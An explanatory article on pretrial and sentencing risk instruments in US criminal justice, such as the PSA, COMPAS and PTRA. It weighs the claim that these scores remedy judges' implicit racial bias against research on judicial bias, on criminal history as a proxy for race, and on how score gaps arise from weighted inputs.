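# Risk Scores in Criminal Justice as a Remedy for Implicit Bias: The Claim and Its Critics

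## What risk scores are and why they were offered as a remedy for biased judging

A risk score in criminal justice is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date or face a new arrest. It comes from a risk instrument, a fixed formula or checklist that turns facts about the person into the score. Nearly every American state and the federal courts use risk instruments at some stage between arrest and the end of parole. Judges see the scores mostly when deciding whom to jail before trial, and in some places when sentencing.

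Courts adopted the instruments to jail fewer people and replace money bail, and many also hoped to remove racial bias from the decision. The argument was that judges are subject to implicit bias, meaning associations or preferences that influence their judgment without their intent or awareness, and that a formula has no such associations. The Marshall Project's *Can Racist Algorithms Be Fixed* (2019) describes this argument and the critics' standard reply that the formulas are based on criminal justice records, which contain racial disparities of their own.

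### What the judge decides, and how fast

At a bail hearing, a judge or magistrate decides what happens to an arrested person until the case ends. The person has not yet been convicted of the charge. The court can release the person on a promise to return (release on recognizance), set conditions such as check-ins or electronic monitoring, require money before release, or order detention. State laws usually tell the judge to weigh many factors, including the offence, ties to the community and ability to pay.

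In practice, bail decisions are often much cruder. Smith (2026), in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, recounts a federal court's findings on Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Up to 45 people at a time went through video hearings of one or two minutes each, almost never with a lawyer. Hearing officers used a schedule that listed a bail amount for each offence, and in 2015 they left that amount unchanged in roughly four out of five cases. In misdemeanor cases, judges who reviewed the amounts a business day later changed fewer than 1 percent of them. In Dallas, hearings routinely took less than 15 seconds per person, according to videos the Texas Observer obtained.

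Hearings in Illinois were slightly longer. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, report on hearings their team watched in four counties in June 2022, before the state abolished cash bail. The hearings typically lasted four to six minutes, and judges gave no reason for 49 to 88 percent of their decisions, depending on the county. When Cook County judges cited something about the defendant, they most often mentioned the risk score or the person's probation or parole status.

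Those minutes matter because people in jail can lose a job or a home and have a harder time preparing a defence. Smith cites research finding that detention before trial raises the likelihood of a guilty plea by 25 percent for reasons unrelated to guilt.

At sentencing, which follows a conviction, the judge chooses between prison and some alternative and sets the length of the sentence. Punishment for the crime is a main consideration, and risk is one concern among others. When a risk score is part of the decision, it usually reaches the judge in a presentence report or on a worksheet that goes with the state's sentencing guidelines.

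### From a record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the best-known pretrial instrument, and it is easy to follow because its developer has published the whole calculation. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, paid for its development. The PSA estimates how likely a released person is to miss a hearing, to be arrested for any new offence, and to be arrested for a new violent offence. Researchers group the first two outcomes under the term "pretrial misconduct".

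Court staff begin with the file. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), from the organisation that supports courts using the PSA, restricts them to adult administrative records. They may not use juvenile history or anything the person tells them in an interview. The manual also settles small questions that turn out to matter. A missed hearing counts, for instance, even if the court later dismissed the case. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors and which prediction each one feeds:

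| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | yes | only if 20 or younger with a violent charge |
| Current charge is violent | | | yes |
| Another charge already pending | yes | yes | yes |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | yes* | yes | yes* |
| Prior felony conviction | yes* | yes | yes* |
| Prior violent conviction | | yes | yes |
| Missed court in the past two years | yes | yes | |
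| Missed court longer ago | yes | | |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | | yes | |

*For these two predictions any prior conviction counts, once, whether misdemeanor or felony.

Each factor carries points, or weights, derived from past cases, which is what "actuarial" means. Researchers examined about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions to see which facts were associated with later missed hearings and arrests, and gave more points to the facts with stronger associations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on scores and judges, note that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for yes-or-no outcomes. It yields an odds ratio for each fact, which is how many times higher the odds of the outcome are when the fact is present. The developers rounded these ratios to whole numbers so that staff could add them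 up.

A hypothetical 25-year-old man is arrested for an ordinary theft. He has an earlier case still open, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing last year. He gets two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. For missing court, he gets one point for the open case, one for the conviction and two for the recent missed hearing. These four points convert to a score of 4. For a new arrest, he gets three points for the open case and one each for the conviction and the missed hearing. These five points also convert to a 4. A separate sum determines whether a report carries a "violence flag", and his does not.

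These scores are only predictions. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* states that the PSA recommends neither release nor detention; each jurisdiction must write its own table assigning a recommended action to every pair of scores. The New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) matches a score of 4 on both scales to release with one phone call and one meeting a month. If the man were 22 and nothing else changed, his youth would add two points, his new-arrest score would rise to 5, and the recommendation would become a call and a meeting every other week. He would have crossed a threshold, a score at which the recommendation changes. The most important threshold in New Jersey is 6, because a 6 on either scale ordinarily produces a recommendation against release.

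Officials chose those thresholds and could have chosen others. They also wrote rules that bypass the score. A charge of murder or carjacking leads to a recommendation against release however low the scores are, and certain weapons charges push the recommendation up one level. Two courts could therefore use the same instrument, get the same scores for the same man and treat him differently.

The judge decides last, with access to the recommendation, the police account and whatever the lawyers say. The judge may depart from the recommendation in either direction, which is called an override.

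Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments that found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for the area under the curve, a measure of how well the scores rank people by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later had the predicted outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1, so the instruments rank people better than chance but make many mistakes.

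### Three other instruments

Northpointe (now Equivant) created COMPAS in 1998 as case-management software for corrections departments, and its use later spread to bail and sentencing. It combines records with a questionnaire on matters such as employment and drug use. The company has not disclosed its full formula. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* recounts the main legal challenge, from Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges arising from a 2013 drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on every scale, and the court imposed a sentence of at least six years in prison. Loomis argued that nobody can contest a secret calculation. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly because the score had been one of many pieces of information.

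Federal courts have their own instrument, the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA). According to U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Risk Assessment*, federal officers use it when they advise judges on release, and it estimates the risk of missed hearings, new arrests and technical violations of release conditions. The American Bar Association lists age and criminal history among the PTRA's inputs, along with education and employment, which the PSA does not use.

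The PTRA sorts people into five risk levels. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20 percent of people at level 5, the highest, pick up a new charge while on release, so the score can easily mislead a reader, who might take that level to mean near-certain trouble. The share of a group that has the predicted outcome is its base rate, and base rates before trial are low. "High risk" usually means riskier than other defendants, and most people labeled that way will not have the predicted outcome.

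Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment is used at sentencing and has a narrower purpose. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* explains that staff complete it for people whose main offence involves drugs or property, to see who qualifies for an alternative to the usual sentence. The state wanted to keep low-risk people out of prison and save the space for violent repeat offenders, according to the Associated Press' *Reports* (2018). A low score is a reason for leniency, and the instrument was never meant to identify people to imprison.

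### From parole boards to bail reform

Statistical prediction entered criminal justice through parole. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess compared the records of 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons and scored them on 21 factors to see who had succeeded. For decades afterward most assessments remained clinical, as The Appeal puts it, meaning that a psychologist or a probation officer gave an opinion.

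Risk instruments for bail came later. Manhattan has used one for more than 50 years, according to The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*. *Revising the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA)*, by Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp, describes how the Speedy Trial Act of 1974 authorised ten pilot agencies in the federal system to check facts about defendants and suggest release conditions. A Virginia commission asked for a pretrial instrument after a 1989 study of overcrowding found that half the people in the state's jails were awaiting trial or sentence. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised came into use for sentencing and probation in the 1990s and is now among the most widely used instruments in the world.

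Risk scores spread quickly in the 2010s, when reformers turned against money bail and needed a replacement. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation launched the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013, and Kentucky adopted it that year. The foundation's *More than 20 cities and states adopt risk assessment tool* (June 2015) reported its adoption by 21 jurisdictions, and by April 2018 more than 600 had inquired about it. New Jersey went furthest. On 1 January 2017 it all but ended money bail, allowed judges to detain people without setting bail, put time limits on cases and introduced the PSA statewide. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, police there consult the score when choosing between a summons and a warrant that leads to jail, and judges see it at the first court appearance.

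The fullest count of how widely these instruments are used comes from their critics. The Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools*, based on research from about 2019 and 2020, found that over 60 percent of Americans lived in a place that used one before trial, though courts score only a small share of those residents. APPR now lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users of the PSA, alongside many counties, and puts the total at hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. Some early backers of pretrial instruments have since turned against them, but *Risk Assessment Landscape*, from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, records wide use at six points, from pretrial release through jail and prison to parole and probation. Few of these systems use artificial intelligence in the current sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one advanced machine-learning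 instrument in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

### The case for the formula

Officials have sometimes plainly presented risk scores as a remedy for bias. The New Jersey Judiciary's *Criminal Justice Reform in New Jersey* (2023), a leaflet for the public, says the PSA uses "bias-free factors" such as age, prior convictions and missed court dates. When the state's system was new, The Washington Times (2017) described it as technology for mitigating racial and class bias at bail hearings.

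Arnold Ventures' *Public Safety Assessment* focuses more on money bail than on how judges think. It argues that bail makes money a proxy for risk, so dangerous people with cash go home while low-risk defendants, often from minorities, stay in jail because they cannot pay. It also says that judges rely on instinct and limited information. The foundation proposed giving them objective information from a calculation that anyone can inspect and that leaves out race, gender, employment, education and drug history. But leaving out race does not settle whether the remaining factors are "bias-free", since a person's record depends on what police and courts did as well as on what the person did.

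Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* defends the scores against this objection by pointing out that judges without a score also consider prior convictions. This is a fair point, because a flawed input counts against the score only to the extent that judges without one would give it less weight or use it better.

Julian Adler of the Center for Justice Innovation has summarised the proponents' argument that judges' discretion is opaque and open to implicit bias, and that an instrument might standardise decisions in a way that outsiders can know. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* cites a jurisdiction where some judges released about 50 percent of defendants and others almost 90 percent. Different caseloads could explain part of that gap, but a fixed formula at least gives two people with identical files the same score, whichever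 judge hears the case.

Risk scores were also offered as a remedy because a formula can be examined. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes this case most carefully. Discrimination is hard to prove because people accused of it may lie about why they decided as they did, or may not know. Implicit bias can also have the most influence on unstructured decisions, such as those made in a two-minute hearing. With a formula, an investigator can change one fact, such as a defendant's age from 25 to 22, and run the case again. Nobody can rerun a judge's decision with only the defendant's race changed. The investigator can also ask what data the developers used and what outcome they designed the formula to predict.

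Kleinberg and colleagues attach conditions that the leaflets omit. They call it naive, even dangerous, to equate "algorithmic" with "objective", because the data can reflect past discrimination (arrest records are their example) and people choose what to predict. They also say the benefit depends on developers keeping their data and letting others examine it. California law now requires some of this. A 2019 statute obliges agencies to validate their pretrial instruments and publish information about them, and the Judicial Council of California (2024) reports under it. COMPAS falls well short of this because its formula is undisclosed, and the American Bar Association complains that much about the PTRA's development and validation is still unknown. The argument from auditing therefore supports only the instruments that outsiders can audit.

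Put together, the remedy claim has four steps:

1. Judges are biased. Left alone, they treat people of different races differently even when those people pose the same risk, and implicit bias is part of the reason.
2. The score is less biased than the judge.
3. Judges follow the score, at least often enough to change who goes to jail.
4. Outcomes become fairer as a result.

Advocates rarely separate these, and two of their common assurances conflict. They say that scores will correct judges' bias, but they also promise people who fear rule by computer that the judge stays in charge. Glenn Grant, the judge who ran New Jersey's court administration, said of the PSA in 2017 that it was "still only a recommendation". A score can correct a judge's bias only if the judge lets it change the decision, so overrides that protect the judge's discretion can also let the original bias back into the decision.

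Evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that an instrument can predict well without predicting better than judges do, and can predict better than judges without improving any decision once they receive its scores as advice. In the extreme cases Brookings gives, an inaccurate score does little harm if every judge ignores it, while a perfectly fair score could do a lot of harm if judges cite it mainly to justify harshness towards Black defendants. Each step therefore needs its own test, and the first concerns judges who decide without a score.

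## How biased unaided judges are, and how much of it is implicit

Psychologists have tested judges' automatic associations and asked them to decide hypothetical cases. Economists have analysed hundreds of thousands of real bail decisions, which show more about what happens to defendants but less about unconscious bias.

### The Implicit Association Test

The standard measure of implicit bias is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task on a computer. In the race version, faces and words appear on the screen one at a time. In one round, the person presses the left key for white faces and good words, and the right key for Black faces and bad words. In the other round, the words swap keys, so white faces are paired with bad words and Black faces with good words. The score is the difference in average response time between the two rounds. Someone who sorts faster when white faces are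 paired with good words has a "white preference".

The test relies on the idea that a strong association provides a shortcut. A person who links white with good only has to decide whether the item on the screen is good or bad, unless the pairing runs against that association. Then they must first work out whether the item is a face or a word, which takes a fraction of a second longer. Most white Americans show a white preference. Black Americans vary much more, and their average is close to neutral.

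Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?*, gave the test to 133 trial judges at judicial education conferences. They call theirs the first study of implicit racial bias among judges. Of the 85 white judges, 87.1 percent showed a white preference. The white judges sorted an average of 216 milliseconds faster when white was paired with good than when black was, compared with 158 milliseconds for white people who had taken the test online. The researchers warn against concluding that judges are more biased than the public, partly because the judges were slower in both rounds and slow responses inflate scores. The black judges, grouped with the few Latino judges, showed no clear preference overall.

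So a professional duty to be impartial does not seem to remove the association. The same judges also decided three hypothetical cases, which bear on the separate question of whether the association affects their decisions.

### Three invented cases

The descriptions of the first two cases left out the defendant's race. Before reading them, the judges did what looked like an exercise in spotting where letters appeared on a screen. During the exercise, words flashed too briefly for most people to read consciously. Half the judges saw words associated with Black Americans, such as "Harlem" and "reggae", and half saw words with no common theme. The judges then chose an outcome for William, a 13-year-old who had shoplifted toys, and for Michael, who was almost 17 and had robbed a shop with a gun. They also predicted how likely each boy was to offend again.

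The flashed words made no overall difference, but Rachlinski and colleagues found a pattern that depended on the judges' IAT scores. After the Black-associated words, judges with a white preference tended to choose harsher outcomes and judges with a Black preference milder ones. The evidence for this is thin, because in both cases the result just missed the usual .05 cutoff for statistical significance (p-values of .07 and .06). The judges' predictions of reoffending showed only a weaker trend in the same direction. That is a problem for the argument for risk scores, because prediction is the part of the judge's work that a score replaces.

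In the third case, the researchers stated the race of the defendant, a high-school basketball player who had injured a teammate and claimed self-defence. Some judges read that he was African American and the victim Caucasian, and the others read the reverse. Among white judges, 73 percent would have convicted the Black defendant and 80 percent the white one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When an earlier team gave the same case to white participants who were not judges, 90 percent would have convicted the Black defendant and 70 percent the white one. The white judges' IAT scores did not predict their verdicts.

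Among Black judges, 92 percent would have convicted the white defendant and 50 percent the Black one. The gap was widest among judges who showed a preference for Black people on the IAT. Because the researchers switched the victim's race along with the defendant's, the judges may have been reacting to either.

Rachlinski and colleagues think the white judges noticed that race was at issue and corrected for it. Most of the judges raised their hands when a presenter asked whether they had suspected the study was about race. They also cite an experiment in which doctors with a stronger preference for white people favoured white patients, but the pattern reversed among doctors who had guessed the experiment's purpose.

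Judges can apparently compensate for implicit bias, at least when something prompts them to. Nobody knows how often they do so on the bench. Defendants' race is usually visible in court, as it was in the third case, and seeing it could prompt judges to correct for bias, but correction takes conscious effort and a bail hearing may last only a minute or two. Judges may also overestimate their ability to avoid bias. At another conference, 35 of 36 judges ranked themselves in the top half of the group at avoiding racial bias.

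### How well the test predicts behaviour

Psychologists have pooled the studies that compare people's IAT scores with how they treat others. They report the link as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that is associated with the score.

*Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) reviewed 122 research reports and found an average correlation of .274 across all topics. Its team included Anthony Greenwald, the test's lead inventor. For attitudes about Black and white people, the average was .236, or about 6 percent of the variation. In 2013, a team of critics led by Frederick Oswald found an average of .148, or about 2 percent. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) attributed most of the difference to which findings each team counted. The earlier review had included only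 results where its authors expected a positive correlation.

*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these reviews, covered 217 reports on many kinds of prejudice, with about 36,000 participants. Greenwald was again a co-author. The results varied so much that the team considered any single average misleading. They expected correlations between IAT scores and behavior to range from −.14, where people with more measured bias discriminate slightly less, to .32. The average correlation was .37 in studies that scored well on a list of design features and .02 in those that scored badly. Half the studies had 40 participants or fewer, too few to detect a weak link reliably. IAT scores did add a little information beyond what people say about their own attitudes.

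Defenders of the test argue that small effects add up. Rachlinski and colleagues point out that American state courts handle about 21 million criminal cases in a typical year, and each involves many decisions. The psychology blog Replication Index, which puts the latest estimate for race at about .10, objects that this argument treats a correlation as a cause. The objection seems right. Even a weak effect could harm many people if the link were causal, but the pooled studies do not establish that it is. We also cannot calculate from these studies what share of the racial gap in jails comes from implicit bias. Judges' actual decisions are better evidence of the size of their bias.

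### Why raw release rates mislead

Judges in New York City released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants in a large sample of cases from 2008 to 2013. The gap could mean that judges treated similar people differently, but it could also arise without unequal treatment. A bail judge needs to know a person's misconduct potential, meaning whether that person would miss court or be arrested again if released.

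Suppose a judge releases 90 percent of defendants who would not commit misconduct and 50 percent of those who would, whatever their race. If 30 percent of white defendants and 40 percent of Black defendants would commit misconduct, the judge will release 78 percent of white defendants and 74 percent of Black defendants. The raw release rates differ by four percentage points, but the unwarranted disparity, which is the racial difference in treatment among people with the same misconduct potential, is zero.

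The difference in misconduct potential could come from poverty, or from police watching Black neighbourhoods more closely and so making more arrests there, rather than from anything innate. Researchers who measure unwarranted disparity take those conditions as given and estimate how much disparity the judge's decisions add.

Researchers have often tried to solve the problem by comparing defendants with similar charges and records. Ian Ayres and Joel Waldfogel found in 1994 that Connecticut judges set bail 25 percent higher for Black defendants than for similar white ones. They controlled for eleven other facts about each case but conceded that they might have missed something the judges could see. So they also looked at the prices charged by bail bond dealers, who lose money if a client disappears. Dealers in New Haven charged minority defendants less, which suggests that these defendants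 were, if anything, less likely to disappear.

Comparing people with the same record can also hide unequal treatment. If judges weigh old convictions more heavily than the risk justifies, and Black defendants have more of them, this creates an unwarranted disparity. A researcher who compares only people with equal records will miss it. Ideally, researchers would compare defendants by whether they would commit misconduct if released, but nobody can observe that for people who stay in jail.

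### What the assignment of judges reveals

Many courts assign bail judges on a rotating schedule. In New York a supervising judge sets the schedule, and most defendants reach court soon after arrest, so police and lawyers have little chance to pick the judge. Economists call this quasi-random assignment because, although the assignment isn't truly random, judges who work the same kind of shift in the same court see a similar mix of defendants. If one releases 80 percent of them and another 70 percent, the difference probably comes from the judges.

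Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, used such assignments in Miami and Philadelphia to study marginal defendants, those whom a lenient judge would release and a strict judge would detain. If judges apply the same standard of risk to both races, marginal white and marginal Black defendants should be rearrested equally often after release. If judges require Black defendants to be lower risk before releasing them, marginal white defendants will be rearrested more often. Average rearrest rates cannot show whether the standards differ, because they include many people whom almost any judge would release.

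In the November 2017 manuscript of the paper, release raised the chance of a new arrest by 24.6 percentage points for marginal white defendants and by 4.9 points for marginal Black defendants. This is strong evidence of a double standard, but the exact size of the gap is less certain, because the same method produced a racial gap of 98.3 points for defendants with above-average predicted risk, which is hard to take literally.

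The economists suspect that judges rely on inaccurate stereotypes that exaggerate how dangerous Black defendants are. Black and white judges both showed the bias, which is hard to explain by simple racial hostility. The bias was also larger among part-time and inexperienced judges. Miami's bail judges worked weekend shifts only once or twice a year, and people who make quick decisions in an unfamiliar job may fall back on stereotypes. If the economists are right, risk scores could help by correcting judges' mistaken beliefs about risk.

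Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated the whole unwarranted disparity, which they call "disparate impact" after the legal doctrine. They analysed 595,186 New York City cases and 268 judges, using a measure they have also applied to algorithms.

The economists first had to estimate what share of defendants of each race would commit misconduct if released. If a judge released everyone, that share could be calculated from records of the defendants' later conduct. No judge does that, but some release about nine in ten. The economists therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent. Their main estimates were 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants.

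With those shares, they could calculate how each judge had treated people with the same misconduct potential. In the invented example above, an observer would see that 78 white defendants were released and 15 of them got into trouble. An observer who also knew that 30 of the original 100 had misconduct potential could infer that the judge had released 15 of those 30 and 63 of the other 70. The same calculation for Black defendants makes the two groups comparable.

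After adjustment for court and time, the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York was 6.8 percentage points. By the economists' most cautious estimate, 4.2 points of that gap (62 percent) were unwarranted disparity, and the rest reflected differences in misconduct potential. Other ways of extending the trend raised the unwarranted share to 79 percent. About 87 percent of judges released white defendants more readily than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

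The result depends on the extended trend, but the estimate from that trend would have to be far off to overturn it. The disparity would vanish only if 51.6 percent of Black defendants had misconduct potential and the white figure stayed the same. The economists got a similar result when they counted only missed hearings, which depend less on where police make arrests. In some of their more demanding checks, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero.

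In *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023) treated judges' decisions as error-prone guesses about who would fail on release. They estimated wrongful detention rates of 39.7 percent for white defendants and 51.4 percent for Black defendants.

### Racial bias, statistical discrimination and motive

A judge can create an unwarranted disparity without prejudice or false beliefs. Economists call it racial bias when a judge applies a stricter standard to one race or holds inaccurate beliefs about its risk, and statistical discrimination when the judge's beliefs are accurate but the judge uses race as a signal of risk. For example, a judge who knows little about a defendant might rely on the average risk of the defendant's racial group. The law forbids this even when the average is correct.

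The test of marginal defendants used in Miami and Philadelphia can detect racial bias but not accurate statistical discrimination. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used a more detailed model of how judges decide and found both in New York. They estimated that 65.1 percent of marginal white defendants would commit misconduct, compared with 57.6 percent of marginal Black defendants, which suggests that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. They also found that judges responded to a higher average risk among Black defendants and had less reliable information about them as individuals.

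The disparity cannot be divided into a fixed percentage from bias and a remainder from statistical discrimination, because some of these causes work in opposite directions. Black defendants' higher average risk makes judges detain more of them. Poorer information about Black defendants has the opposite effect, because it makes judges rely more on the group average, and even the average Black defendant is safe enough to release by the judges' own standard. When the economists simulated judges without racial bias, the 4.7-point disparity in their model reversed, leaving white defendants between 0.6 and 4.2 points less likely to be released than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

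It is even harder to say how much of the racial bias is implicit. Court records contain the defendant's race, the decision and what happened afterwards, so a judge who knowingly holds Black defendants to a stricter standard can leave the same record as one who does so unknowingly. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull state that their measure covers both conscious and unconscious uses of race, as well as the use of other facts correlated with race. The IAT study did measure judges' implicit associations, but the judges were anonymous and their cases invented, so nobody can check whether those with the strongest associations also jailed more Black defendants.

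The first step of the remedy claim therefore has uneven support. Good evidence shows that judges in several large cities treated Black and white defendants of equal risk differently. Implicit bias is plausibly part of the reason, but no one has measured how large a part. That gap may not matter much for the remedy, since a formula that ignores race would bypass a judge's conscious prejudice as well as unconscious bias. Disparity that does not start in the judge's mind is a larger problem for the remedy.

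### Disparity that runs through policy

In the federal courts, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, checks records and recommends detention or release. *Place Matters* (Skeem, Montoya and Lowenkamp, 2022) found that judges' decisions agreed with the recommendation 87 percent of the time. Officers also complete the PTRA, the federal risk instrument, so their recommendations are not entirely unaided, but they still involve a good deal of personal judgment.

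In *Understanding racial disparities in pretrial detention recommendations to shape policy reform*, Skeem, Montoya and Lowenkamp (2023) examined recommendations for 149,815 defendants in 81 federal districts, mostly to find out how racial differences arise. Officers were 34 percent more likely to recommend detention for Black defendants than for white ones. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference arises through particular intermediate factors. They attributed up to 79 percent of the gap to factors that officers are supposed to consider under policy, such as the current charge, ties to the community and criminal history.

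Criminal history alone accounted for about 70 percent of the gap, according to *Policies, not 'bad apples,' are behind racial disparities in jail, say researchers* (Pohl, 2023), a news release from the researchers' university. In the release, Skeem says that concentrating only on measures such as implicit bias training "would leave most of the problem unaddressed". She also describes reports that mention the same incident two or three times, or bring up a ten-year-old speeding ticket.

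Personal bias still seems to play a part, because the racial gap was largest in ambiguous cases, including those where the defendant had little or no record and the officer had to rely more on judgment. But the share of the gap that policy factors don't explain can also include conscious bias, class prejudice and relevant facts missing from the data, so it doesn't measure implicit bias alone. The 79 percent that policy factors do explain isn't necessarily fair either, since an officer can follow the rules exactly and still give an old conviction more weight than it deserves as a sign of risk.

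In New York, by contrast, the release gap fell only from 6.8 to 5.2 points, or by about a quarter, when Arnold, Dobbie and Hull accounted for defendants' records, charges and other recorded characteristics. The methods differ, so the two results are only roughly comparable. Still, personal judgment may matter more in New York, where judges decide within minutes, than in the federal system, where officers write long reports under instructions that stress criminal history.

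How much a risk score could achieve by removing implicit bias therefore depends on the court. By the federal estimate, a tool that removed all personal bias and changed nothing else could leave almost four-fifths of the gap, and implicit bias would be only part of what it removed. There may be more to gain in New York. But risk instruments also rely on the factor that accounted for most of the federal gap, since seven of the nine items in the PSA concern a defendant's earlier or pending cases.

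## How criminal history and other inputs carry race into a score

No risk instrument in common use includes race as an input. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, surveyed eight formulas used by police, courts and parole boards, and none included it. Most lawyers assume that the US Constitution would forbid a formula from using race, although no court had ruled on the point when Yang and Dobbie wrote.

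Scores can still differ by race if the inputs do. A proxy variable is an input other than race that is correlated with race, so it can carry racial differences into the score. The textbook example is a postcode, which often predicts a defendant's race in a segregated city.

Developers disagree about which proxies to remove. The PSA's developers left out education, neighbourhood and socioeconomic status. The US Parole Commission dropped employment, education and living arrangements from its Salient Factor Score because it considered them "heavily correlated with race". Virginia's sentencing commission found that race predicted reoffending but excluded it, reasoning that race was "standing in" for things like poor schools and a lack of jobs. Yet its instrument counts employment and marital status. Yang and Dobbie call the pattern haphazard because even developers who removed some correlates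 of race kept the current charge or the criminal record.

A defendant's record is also correlated with race. Among men whom New York City judges released between 2008 and 2013, Black defendants had on average 2.3 prior misdemeanor convictions and 1.9 missed hearings, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 for white defendants. Opponents of pretrial instruments report on their campaign page *criminal justice bias* that 95 percent of the jurisdictions in their database count prior arrests, current charges or pending charges, none of which requires a conviction.

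### Harcourt on records, Starr on poverty

In *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2010), the law professor Bernard Harcourt objects to the criminal record itself as an input. He was answering reformers who hoped that risk scores would make it politically safe to reduce the prison population. He argues that risk has "collapsed into" prior criminal history, which has become a proxy for race, so any policy that sorts people by risk will also sort them by race. According to Marquette University Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010), he expected early release to go disproportionately to white prisoners.

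In an invented example, a prison holds 500 Black and 500 white people, and the authorities free the 200 with the lowest scores. Because the white prisoners have shorter records, 130 of those released are white and 70 are Black. The number of Black prisoners falls from 500 to 430, but their share of the prison population rises from 50 to 54 percent. A reformer who cares most about reducing the number of Black people in prison would welcome this policy, but Harcourt, who worries about racial imbalance, would oppose it.

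Harcourt (2015) renewed the argument in an article with the same title and warned of a "ratchet effect" on everyone in the higher-risk categories, with lasting damage to their work, education and families. The PSA could produce this effect, for example, because it adds points for an earlier sentence to jail or prison, so a harsh sentence today raises the person's score after the next arrest. Harcourt would rather send fewer people to prison. His claim that scores will "unquestionably" make racial imbalance worse is too strong, because the effect depends on how authorities would choose whom to release without them.

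Sonja Starr, also a law professor, objects to nearly the opposite set of inputs. In a 2014 article on "evidence-based sentencing", Starr attacked instruments that count unemployment, low education, family circumstances or lack of money. These facts have no bearing on how much blame a person deserves for the crime. They are correlated with race and poverty, so counting them concentrates punishment on groups that already bear most of it. Starr called the practice "overt discrimination based on demographic and socioeconomic status". Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, raised a similar objection the same year and included neighbourhood among the facts that should not lengthen a sentence.

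Starr accepts criminal history as a legitimate input at sentencing. Many people think a repeat offender deserves more punishment, so the record bears on blame as well as risk. This reasoning does not apply to bail, where the court has not convicted the defendant of the charge and is not supposed to punish anyone. Counting old convictions in a pretrial instrument is justified only if they are shown to predict what the defendant will do if released.

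### How differences in inputs become a difference in scores

Average scores that differ by race do not prove that anything is wrong, for the same reason that raw release rates do not. The useful comparison is between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, worked out exactly where a gap between those groups comes from. Their result applies to any formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

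**Δ = Σ Γₖ × βₖ**

Here Δ is the unwarranted gap, meaning how much higher Black defendants score on average than white defendants with equal misconduct potential. For each input k, Γₖ is the racial gap in that input among people with equal misconduct potential, and βₖ is the input's weight in the score formula. The symbol Σ means to add up the products βₖΓₖ over all inputs.

Suppose an instrument starts every defendant at a predicted risk of 20 percent, then adds or subtracts points for four facts. The numbers below are invented and describe only defendants who would stay out of trouble if released.

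| Input | Weight (points) | Black defendants with it | White defendants with it | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior conviction | +20 | 50% | 35% | +3 |
| Missed an earlier hearing | +10 | 30% | 20% | +1 |
| Current charge is drink-driving | −10 | 5% | 15% | +1 |
| Lives outside the county | +10 | 10% | 20% | −1 |
| **Unwarranted gap** | | | | **+4** |

The Black defendants have an average score of 33.5 percent and the white defendants 29.5 percent, although none of them would miss court or be arrested again. If the gaps in the inputs are the same among defendants who would do either, the unwarranted gap for the whole instrument is four percentage points.

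Most of the gap comes from prior convictions, which differ greatly by race and carry a large weight. Doubling that weight would raise the total gap to seven points. A drink-driving charge lowers the score and is more common among white defendants, so it also widens the gap. Living outside the county favours Black defendants and offsets part of the gap from the other inputs. Gaps from different inputs could in principle cancel out completely, but Arnold and his co-authors think this is unlikely to happen by chance.

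Leaving race out of the formula removes only the part of the gap that comes from scoring race directly. If the instrument had added five points for being Black, deleting that item would shrink the gap by five points. The other four inputs would still produce the same four-point gap, provided their weights did not change.

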